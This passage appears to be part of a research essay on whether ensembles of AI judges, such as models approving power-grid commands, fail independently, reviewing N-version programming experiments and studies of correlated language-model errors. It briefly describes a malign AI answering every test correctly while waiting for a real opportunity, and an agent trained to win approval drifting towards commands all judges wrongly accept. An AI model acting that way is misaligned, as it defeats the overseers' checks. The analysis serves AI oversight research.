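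Littlewood points out that β may not stay constant as systems improve. Suppose testing removes only the faults peculiar to each system, and reduces p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the common-cause part stays at 5 in 100,000, β rises from 5% to 50% and the floor stays the same. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. This could happen with AI if developers all trained their systems to pass the same safety tests, because the remaining failures would be the ones those tests miss.

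The assumption that a common cause defeats every system at once is too strong for most training data, since two models can learn different things from the same page. The assumption fits better when the systems depend on the same information while running. If the grid company's three judges all read one sensor feed, and the feed wrongly reports that a line is out of service, all three may approve a disastrous command. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) stresses this kind of dependence, which can just as easily come from a corrupted search index or a shared software tool. Training the judges differently won't help much against a faulty feed, but a second set of sensors might.

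The vote-counting software also sets a floor on the risk of failure, as von Neumann recognised. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) combines this floor with the beta factor in a formula for three AI agents under majority voting. The formula expresses common-cause failures as a fraction of the strongest agent's failures, because any cause that defeats all the agents must defeat the strongest. Adding a much better system can therefore lower the common-cause floor, but adding more systems of the same quality cannot.

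*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) points out that positive dependence is harmful when a loss requires every component to fail, but helpful when any single failure is enough. Three judges that each refuse 1% of good commands would together block only 1% of them if they always refused the same ones, compared with about 3% if their refusals were independent. An ensemble that rarely blocks good commands may therefore have highly correlated members and offer little protection.

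### When nobody knows whether the training method works

Hardware engineers had a similar model to Eckhardt and Lee's. In the version Hughes published in 1987, as Littlewood describes it, a component's chance of failing depends on how stressful its environment is. Suppose a nuclear plant has two identical emergency cooling pumps, either of which is enough on its own. If the first fails to start, the conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the second is more likely to fail as well. In the worst case, every environment makes either both pumps fail or neither, so the second pump adds no protection.

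For an ensemble of AI systems, the training method can take the place of the environment. Suppose a developer trains five systems by one method and thinks there is a 5% chance that the method is bad. A bad method produces a malign system 90% of the time, and a good one does so once in 1,000 runs. Before training, the chance that any particular system will be malign is

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.046.

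Raising this to the fifth power gives about 2 in 10 million. But the runs are independent only once it is settled whether the method is good or bad. The chance that all five systems are malign is

0.05 × 0.9⁵ + 0.95 × 0.001⁵ ≈ 0.03.

The risk with five systems is about 3%, roughly 140,000 times the naive figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the method is bad. Training five systems instead of one reduces the risk by only about a third.

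The correlation comes from the developer's uncertainty about the method. The method is either good or bad, and in either case the runs are independent. The 5% is a measure of the developer's ignorance rather than a frequency, since nobody is drawing methods at random. But the developer has to decide whether to deploy the systems before knowing which case is the real one, so the probability relevant to that decision has to average over both. Under that average, the outcomes of the training runs are correlated. If the developer discovers that one of the five systems is malign, the probability that the method is bad rises from 5% to about 98%, and the probability that any other system is malign rises from under 5% to 88%.

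Adding more systems eventually helps, because even a bad method occasionally yields a benign one. With ten systems, the chance that all are malign is about 1.7%. Reducing it to 1 in 10,000 takes 59 systems. But these figures depend heavily on the assumption that a bad method makes 90% of its systems malign. If it made only half of them malign, five systems would reduce the risk to about 0.16%. If it made all of them malign, the risk would stay at 5% however many systems the developer trained. To tell which case applies, the developer would have to know how a bad method behaves, and a developer who knew that much could probably avoid using one.

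The model allows only two kinds of method and its numbers are guesses, but its structure fits the worry about malign dispositions better than that of the other models. A developer can learn something about θ by testing systems on many inputs, but may have no reliable way to find out whether a training method instils the right aims. The same uncertainty then applies to every system the method produces. The model expresses Demski's doubt about the consensus algorithm in numbers.

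Adding a second method reduces the risk far more efficiently than training more systems by the first. Suppose the second method also has a 5% chance of being bad, independently of the first, and the same rates of malign systems. With one system from each method, the chance that both are malign is 0.2%, about the same as the chance that 30 systems trained by the first method are all malign. This is the Littlewood–Miller argument applied to alignment methods rather than to inputs, and here too the result depends on the covariance. If both methods rely on the same untested idea about how training shapes a system's aims, the second might have a 50% chance of being bad whenever the first is. The chance that both systems are malign would then be about 2%, ten times as high.

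## Experiments with separately written programs

Researchers have measured how often separately written computer programs fail together, but nobody has measured this for AI systems that approve grid commands. In these experiments, several people, or lately several AI systems, separately write the same program. The researchers then run all the versions on the same inputs and count how often more than one version fails on the same input.

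### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students each write a program for an imaginary missile defence system. The program reads up to 100 radar echoes, checks 15 geometric conditions (for instance, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The problem came from an aerospace company, and researchers had already cleared up ambiguities in the specification during an earlier experiment. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine worked from the same document and were told not to discuss the project with each other.

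Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used different tests for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. A program failed on an input if it crashed or got any of its 241 outputs wrong. The inputs represented unusual radar events. If such an event happens every ten minutes, a million correspond to about 20 years of use.

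The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. If failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations higher, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

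All the common faults in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so they probably didn't arise just because students at one university had the same teachers. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds the numbers. Others tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot to check for 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blame these mistakes on gaps in the programmers' mathematics rather than on the specification. The programmers also gave surprisingly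 similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's idea of a difficulty function.

Programs with the same mistake did not always fail together. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Conversely, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that some apparently different mistakes led to correlated failures, because certain special cases cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. A search for common mistakes could therefore mislead in either direction, so finding out how often two systems fail together requires running them on the same inputs.

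### The dispute over method

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had not really tested their method. They thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity, the programming process was casual and the testing was inadequate. In their own experiment at UCLA, teams wrote six versions of a flight-control program in six languages, under stricter rules. They found 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of faults was identical.

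In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that this result does not contradict theirs. The UCLA researchers had counted identical faults, but independence is a property of failures, and they had published no test of it. Their 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the teams little room to differ. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, had collected 20 programs from four universities using a method closely related to UCLA's, and it also found that failures were not independent.

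Knight and Leveson made a stronger case about independence than their critics did, but one of the criticisms matters for AI ensembles. Mark Joseph argued that an N-version system produces a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever a majority failed in any way. They replied that producing no result is also a failure, since otherwise a program that always aborted would be perfectly reliable. That reply works for flight control, which has to keep running, but the grid company can usually refuse a command with little harm, so Joseph's definition suits it better. A recount that took the vote separately on each output gave identical results, so the choice of definition made no difference in this experiment.

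*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives a better reason to doubt that the result generalises. The launch program combines many conditions with "or", so a mistake in evaluating one condition affects the answer only when all the others are false. Suppose the others are all false on a proportion P₀ of inputs, and two programs independently make mistakes on the remaining condition with probabilities a and b. The programs then fail with probabilities aP₀ and bP₀. If these failures were independent, both programs would fail together with probability abP₀². They actually do so with probability abP₀, which is 1/P₀ times as high.

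Bishop thinks this effect could make coincident failures in the launch program ten to a hundred times as common as independence would predict, which would make the program something of a worst case. But approval by AI judges could have the same structure. If a judge overlooks one danger in a command, the mistake does no harm when the judge refuses the command for another reason. The mistake matters only on commands with no other visible danger, and those are the same commands for every judge.

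Programs with less scope for this masking still showed dependent failures. In the NASA experiment, according to Bishop, majority voting among three versions reduced the average failure rate by a factor of only four compared with a single version. A later flight-control experiment at a university and the aerospace firm Rockwell followed the critics' method and achieved a factor of about 13. Better specifications and testing probably help, but Bishop still found that common faults seriously limit the benefit.

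### Several ordinary versions or one good one

Using several versions can be worth the cost even when their failures are correlated. In 1997 the software engineer Les Hatton compared spending the same money on several programs of ordinary quality with spending it on one program of the highest quality. Aircraft makers had disagreed about this, with Boeing choosing a single version for the 777 and Airbus relying at least partly on several. Hatton concluded that several versions were better, and that their advantage would grow as reliability targets became stricter.

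Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) report in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* that, in the Knight–Leveson data, the average single program failed 698 times per million inputs and the average majority-voting trio failed 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed only about once per million inputs, so correlated failures eliminated most of the theoretical gain. Even so, a developer building a single program would have to make it 19 times more reliable than an ordinary one to match the average trio.

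Hatton's claim that the advantage of voting grows as programs improve is less certain than the rest of his argument. Littlewood and colleagues simulated better programming by removing the worst programs from the Knight–Leveson set one at a time. The gain from voting fell from 19-fold to sevenfold after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92-fold after fifteen. In the NASA data, the gain tended to be smaller where single programs failed less often. Across six operating conditions, the largest gain was 64-fold, in a condition where single programs failed more than 6,000 times in a million, and the smallest was about twofold, in the one where they failed 38 times in a million.

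Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, and they conclude that it is very difficult to tell in advance which trend will apply. Developers of AI systems face the same difficulty. Measurements on today's fairly unreliable systems may overstate or understate the gain from combining more reliable ones.

The 19-fold figure comes from one problem and one group of programmers. Popov and Strigini, in *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, call Hatton's argument tentative and say that nobody can settle such disputes without an agreed way to estimate the benefit in a particular case. Knight and Leveson say that most of the experiments did not compare N-version programming with other uses of the money, such as better testing or formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification).

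### The same program written by AI agents

AI agents have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce. Ron and colleagues used them to repeat the Knight–Leveson experiment with the same specification and acceptance procedure. They built 23 agents from 23 models and five harnesses, and had each agent write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

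More than half of the 48 programs never failed, and the average was 387 failures per program, a little over half the students' figure. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, 3.7 times the 115 expected if failures were independent. One very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, makes this excess look much milder than the tenfold excess of 1986, because it accounts for about three-quarters of the expected coincidences. Without it, about 30 coincidences would be expected, but a single bug shared by many other programs would still cause 419.

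That bug occurs in the test of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The test should use the smallest circle that contains the points, but many of the programs used the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same unless the points form a triangle with an angle of more than 90 degrees. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but they are nearly in a line, so their circumcircle has a radius of about 5. A program with the bug would wrongly output that they do not fit inside a circle of radius 2.

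Ron and colleagues found this mistake in all three languages and in programs by agents from several vendors. Their example is a Pascal program by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Acceptance testing was unlikely to catch the bug, which shows up on only 419 inputs in a million. A program that had it would pass 200 random tests 92% of the time. Ron and colleagues also compared pairs of programs that had each failed at least once. Both programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 81 of the 146 pairs written in different languages and in 87 of the 158 pairs written by different agent systems. Among the five systems, only OpenAI's Codex produced no accepted program that failed.

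A rarer fault resembles the students' cosine mistake of forty years earlier. Some programs by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used the complement of an angle instead of the angle itself, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the specification requires. In this case Ron and colleagues do blame the specification, for leaving open which angle to use.

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible trios from the 48 programs and applied a majority vote. Average failures per million fell from 387 to 131, but would have fallen below 0.5 if the programs had failed independently. No trio failed more than 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting eliminated nearly all the mistakes that only one program made, and the circle bug caused almost all the remaining failures.

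The published totals are what one would expect if 18 of the 48 programs had this bug. About 31% of the trios would then contain at least two such programs and fail on all 419 inputs, and those failures alone would give an average of 131 per trio. Requiring unanimity would lower the average to about 20, because only about 5% of the trios would consist entirely of programs with the bug. If the programs failed independently, that rule would be expected to fail less than once in ten billion inputs. The number of failures also depends heavily on which programs are combined. Two-thirds of the trios never failed, while a trio with the bug in all three programs would fail 419 times under either rule.

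Ron and colleagues consider their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with AI agents is useful. Combining programs did help, but the average trio failed a third as often as the average single program, a much smaller improvement than the 19-fold gain in the students' experiment. A developer who happened to choose Codex would have seen no failures from a single program, although nobody could have known that beforehand. The experiment used only one specification, and each agent wrote only one program in each language, so another round of programs might share a different bug or none.

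### Generated code across many problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader experiment in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed a few basic tests, they measured how often the remaining ones failed the same tests as each other.

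The similarity score for a pair of programs is the number of standard deviations by which the number of tests both failed exceeds the number expected if their failures were independent. Suppose two programs each fail two tests out of ten. If their failures are independent, they will have 0.4 failed tests in common on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.53. If they fail the same two tests, their score is (2 − 0.4) / 0.53, or about 3. A score of 0 means the programs share as many failures as expected by chance, and a negative score means they share fewer.

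The average was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures become more alike on difficult inputs. But part of the increase arises because the highest possible score rises with the number of tests, from 3 for the ten ordinary tests of each problem to about 4.4 for a typical set of 20 or so edge cases. Relative to those limits, the increase is modest, and the overlap is already large on ordinary inputs. The score is also not adjusted for some tests being harder than others, so overlap caused by those differences cannot be separated from overlap caused by similar reasoning by the models.

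The choice of model mattered most. Two programs by the same model scored on average 0.36 higher than two by different models on ordinary inputs, and 0.78 higher on edge cases. Programming language had a smaller effect. Pairs of Python programs scored 2.34, and pairs of one Python and one Java program scored 1.88. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when Nogueira and colleagues asked for unconventional solutions. Giving each system a differently worded request, as Turchin suggests, may therefore help with misunderstandings of the request but do little about errors of reasoning.

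Stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, probably because they avoid the simple errors that weaker models share. The least similar pair was OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a score of 0.80, while some pairs of weak models scored as high as 2.40. On one problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that were too slow for large inputs. The greater variety among stronger models is encouraging for ensembles of capable systems, but the study did not include the largest models of its time, and the pattern may not hold for tasks such as answering questions. Programs written by the same strong model still tended to fail together.

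Majority voting gave a small gain. A single program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time, compared with 90% for three programs and 91% for five. That was a little under half of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and about a quarter when all the programs came from the same model. No combination of models beat GPT-OSS alone, which reached 98%, while the best pair reached 97%. One reason is that two weak programs can outvote a strong one.

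Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They used overall totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on the grid's layout. Programs like these can sometimes correct one another because they fail on different inputs. But an assessor would be wrong to infer from the variety of failures that the programs reason differently, and an input that exposed the shared flaw directly could make them all fail.

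### From coding mistakes to catastrophic behaviour

The two launch-program experiments counted an error in any of a program's 241 outputs as a failure, though only one of those outputs is the launch decision. A program that failed thousands of times might therefore have ordered fewer wrong launches than one that failed only a few times. The experiments measure how often errors of any kind coincide, so applying their results to catastrophes requires assuming that the worst errors coincide about as often as the rest.

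These experiments also provide unusually favourable conditions for finding errors, because each task had a fixed specification and a reference answer for every input. Nobody has a reference answer for each command on a power grid, and requests to AI systems are usually vaguer than a contest problem. Nogueira and colleagues argue that independence is even less likely in realistic tasks, because ambiguity adds to the existing difficulties. Bishop describes a supporting experiment in which three experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a protection system for a nuclear reactor. Every fault found by comparing the programs came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements, and two of these faults affected two of the three programs.

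A million inputs is also too few to reveal the rarest failures. Two-thirds of the trios of AI-written programs had no failures in the million-input test, but the programs in some of those trios may share a bug that shows up once in a hundred million inputs. The test would probably miss such a bug. The grid company's target allowed about one catastrophe in ten billion decisions, so the bug would be a hundred times too frequent.

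Most importantly, these failures were honest mistakes. A program with the circle bug fails whenever it receives the relevant kind of triangle, whether or not anyone is watching or the error has consequences. Its faults are dispositions in the sense used earlier, so the experiments are good evidence that separately developed systems can acquire the same false belief or faulty method. But a malign system could answer all million test inputs correctly while it waited for a real opportunity, and the rate at which programmers misunderstand geometry is weak evidence of how often different training runs would produce such a system.

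## Whether separately trained models make the same mistakes

Since 2025, researchers have compared the mistakes of hundreds of language models on exam questions, forecasts, job applications and factual claims. These tasks are more like the grid company's than programming is, because each model reads a description and gives a verdict. The studies cover only errors, and two models can share a false belief about electrical transformers without sharing any aims.

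### Measuring shared error

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so a useful measure of shared mistakes has to account for accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 70, each is the only one right on another 10, and both are wrong on the remaining 10. They choose the same wrong option on 6 of those 10.

The simplest measure is how often the models agree when both are wrong, which here is 60%. Models that picked wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. This measure doesn't account for how often both models are wrong. The error correlation, ρ, does, but it doesn't account for which wrong option they choose. If their errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 4% of the questions (20% × 20%) rather than 10%. Dividing the excess, 0.06, by 0.2 × 0.8 gives ρ = 0.375. A value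 of 0 means the errors are uncorrelated, and 1 means the models err on exactly the same questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both kinds of information in a measure they write as κp:

κp = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is how often the models agree, and c_exp is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. In the example, c_obs is 0.70 + 0.06 = 0.76 and c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.653, so κp is about 0.31. It would be 0.42 if the models had given the same wrong answer to all ten questions they both missed, and 0.13 if they had never given the same wrong answer. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

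A judge that approves or refuses commands has only one way to be wrong about a bad one, so agreement when both are wrong is always 100% and therefore useless to the grid company. The company needs to know how often two judges fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split this into a part due to the individual error rates and a part due to correlation:

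P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the two systems have the same small probability p of failing, the probability that both fail is close to p² + ρp, so ρ sets a floor on the risk much as the beta factor does. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculated the effect of the second term for self-driving cars. Adding a second system reduces the risk by at most a factor of 100 if the correlation is 0.01, and by at most 2.5 if it is 0.4.

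### How much error language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the other with 71 models and about 14,000. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% by chance, and 60% on the second, compared with 33%. Nearly every pair agreed more often than chance would predict. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their deviations from human ratings was about 0.65.

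They then used regression to find which pairs agreed most. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer added only 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. On the first leaderboard, sharing a developer or a base architecture added 7 or 8 points, and the same difference in accuracy added 5. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so using both as judges would provide little more independent checking than using one. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models.

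A judge is also worse at reviewing the work of a model similar to itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate. The grid company's judges should therefore differ from the agent that proposes the commands as well as from one another.

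Forecasting gives even higher correlations. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events with known outcomes, taken from the prediction site Metaculus. Spiro defined the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Some models might have seen the outcomes in their training data, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 27% of questions on which all three were extremely confident and right. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

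Spiro suggests that the models may err together because they learned from much of the same web text, received similar training from human feedback, or share the transformer architecture, but the study cannot separate these causes. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' biases varied across five subjects in much the same way as the models' did. This is evidence that the models absorbed human biases from their training text, but it is weak because it covers so few subjects.

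Spiro's correlations probably overstate how many mistakes the models share. Two perfect forecasters of coin tosses would both give heads a 50% chance every time, and their errors, as Spiro defines them, would be perfectly correlated although neither had made a mistake. But chance can't explain all of the correlation. The Metaculus community's forecasts had about half the mean squared error of the models', so better forecasts were possible, and all three models overestimated how often events would happen.

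Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models were wrong 28% to 36% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors (ρ) was 0.39. By a standard formula, n judges carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, which is about 2.2 for nine judges. With the same correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/ρ, or about 2.6 votes. The best single judge did as well as the panel's majority vote on this test and better on two similar ones.

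All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would almost never produce even one such item. On 29 of the 51, they all chose the same wrong label. A unanimity rule would have let through those 29 errors, about a tenth of the 282 made by the best judge, while leaving two-thirds of the items undecided. Independent errors would have allowed a much larger reduction, but this one is still worth having if refusing to decide does little harm. The items' difficulty for people, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall from independence.

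Pairwise correlations can also underestimate how often all the models in a large ensemble fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%), whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The gap grew with the number of models, as would be expected if there are some problems that every model gets wrong. The best single model failed on 16.4% of the problems, about three times the rate at which all 67 failed together. These figures are rough because there were only 17 joint failures, and an error in the answer key or the automatic marking would also look like a failure by every model.

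*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* uses a file compressor to predict shared errors without an answer key. If two models' responses to the same prompt compress much better together than separately, the models probably write in similar ways. The resulting measure of diversity excludes similarity that the responses' length and the characters used in them would explain. Across 38 models and 100 open-ended prompts, it had a correlation of −0.22 with how often two models chose the same wrong answer on other tests, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was negative on all ten tests but roughly halved when better measures of meaning were used.

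Under majority voting, the most diverse groups of five models gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of equal accuracy. When four of the five had to agree, the diverse groups abstained more often but were no more accurate on the questions they answered. The gain may be small partly because the available models varied little. They came from 20 providers, but the study suggests that their data, architectures and training procedures have converged, and that some models may have been trained on the outputs of others.

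### Whether stronger models err more alike

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same trend, but in Nogueira and colleagues' study of generated code, stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. If Goel and colleagues are right, ensembles will offer less protection as AI systems improve.

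Some of the conflict comes from how the studies measure similarity. The score Nogueira and colleagues use is the error correlation multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. With ten tests, their average score of 2.04 corresponds to a correlation of 0.68, and the score of their least similar pair of models corresponds to 0.27. But when two programs fail at different rates, the correlation can't reach 1. Suppose a strong model's program fails one of ten tests, and a weak model's program fails that test and four others. The correlation is only 0.33, even though the weak program passes no test that the strong one fails. A strong model compared mostly with weaker ones will therefore look distinctive even if the weaker models could not correct any of its errors. Goel and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing models of similar accuracy.

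Their measure may exaggerate the similarity of strong models. It assumes that independent models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, but capable models can rule out the absurd ones, so two of them will often choose the same plausible wrong answer without sharing a flaw. Mistakes in the answer key can also make strong models look more similar. If the key is wrong for 3 questions in 100, those questions account for at most 3 of the 40 apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, but up to 3 of the 10 apparent errors of one that scores 90%. Two strong models will usually both answer those questions correctly, and their agreement will be counted as a shared error.

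Another possible cause is a preference for particular answer letters. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that this was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from their overall skill. But the pattern depended on one very small model, so it is unlikely to explain a trend among the strongest models.

How often models fail together also depends on the type of task. Chen gave models a graduate-level science test in multiple-choice form, and on each of the 130 questions at least one model was right. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions from the same test. With only a few options, at least one of many models is likely to guess correctly. The multiple-choice format can therefore hide joint failures while making models' wrong answers look more alike.

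The age of the models may also matter. Nogueira and colleagues' strongest models, including GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3.2, came out after Goel and colleagues published their results, so newer models may make more distinctive mistakes. Neither study tested this, and the results may be compatible without it, because mistakes seem to become more alike as accuracy rises among equally good models, while a strong model and a weak one fail differently. Kim and colleagues also found this trend in the CV ratings, so multiple-choice options can't fully explain it. None of these studies has tested the trend on today's strongest systems using free-form answers and a carefully checked answer key.

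Joint failures can become rarer even if models' errors become more alike. Two models that each err on 30% of questions, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, are both wrong on about 15%. If better training cuts each model's error rate to 10% but raises the correlation to 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5%. The improvement comes entirely from the lower error rate, and the second model is now right on a slightly smaller share of the questions the first gets wrong.

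Safety targets involve much lower error rates than these, and errors may be more correlated at those rates. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks on separate sets of handwritten letters, then sorted the test images by how uncertain the networks were. The correlation between the two networks' errors was about 0.3 for the eighth of the images where they were most uncertain, and at least 0.96 for the half where they were most confident. Some of the confident errors may be mislabelled images. But if models generally share their confident mistakes, correlations from exams with error rates of 20% or 30% understate the correlation between judges that fail once in 10,000 decisions.

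### What makes models differ

Sampling the same model again adds little independent information. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made back-of-the-envelope numerical estimates. Their errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. By the formula Kohli uses, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and 30 from different models to about 1.7.

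Most of what researchers know about random seeds comes from work on reward models, which score a language model's outputs roughly as a person would and so guide its training. This training tends to push the language model towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried to prevent this by fine-tuning five copies of one pretrained model with different seeds. One of their methods uses the lowest of the five scores, which works like a unanimity rule. It practically eliminated the problem when the scores were used only to pick the best of many outputs. With reinforcement learning, they also needed a small penalty for moving too far from the original language model. Their experiment used a larger reward model in place of human judgement, which made the true score easy to measure but may have made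 the task unrealistically clean.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on human preferences, varying the pretraining as well as the fine-tuning. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five models and fine-tuned each one five times. The resulting reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed about outputs that one of them had ranked highly. Reward models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same outputs. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds therefore worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and both did better than a single model.

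Neither kind of ensemble solved the problem, because all the members shared some errors. Language models trained to write factual summaries made them too short, and those trained to be helpful overused formulaic layouts. Changing the seeds could not remove a bias that all the reward models had learned from the same preference data. The grid company could have the same problem if it trained its agent to get commands approved. The training would push the agent towards commands that all three judges wrongly accept, even if those commands are rare in normal use.

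*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that needs less compute because the ensemble members share one base model and differ only in a final scoring layer. Later work on language models shows that some errors persist even when the models differ by much more than their random seed.

Giving models different architectures often does surprisingly little to stop them making the same mistakes. In the handwriting experiment, changing the architecture or the method of choosing starting weights left the correlation at 0.71, while training the networks on separate data reduced it to 0.58. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' comparison of image-recognition models also suggested that data matters more than architecture. For language models, Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that using Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, may not be enough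 to make errors more diverse.

Adding a model that learned the task differently may help more. In one document-sorting task in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), pairs of generative language models shared 52% of their errors on average, compared with about 13% if the errors had been unrelated. RoBERTa, an older kind of language model that relied more on labelled examples of the task, made different errors. By analogy, a judge trained mainly on records of the grid's own behaviour might add more to the ensemble than a third general-purpose language model, if it was accurate enough.

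Using models from different developers usually reduces shared mistakes, but only modestly. On an easy mixture of tests, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. On a harder mixture, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. In the numerical estimates, models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families. The table below lists the main comparisons. The tasks differ between rows, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

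| Difference between the two models | Study | Correlation without it | Correlation with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rather than a second sample | *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Another model rather than a second sample | Chen | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| New architecture | Gottschalk and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Separate training data | Gottschalk and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.58 |
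| Another provider, easy tests | Chen | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Another provider, harder test | Chen | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Another model family | Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |

### What greater difference costs

A lower correlation does not always mean fewer joint failures. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether factual claims were true, and used simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, although the correlation still fell. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the models came from the same family.

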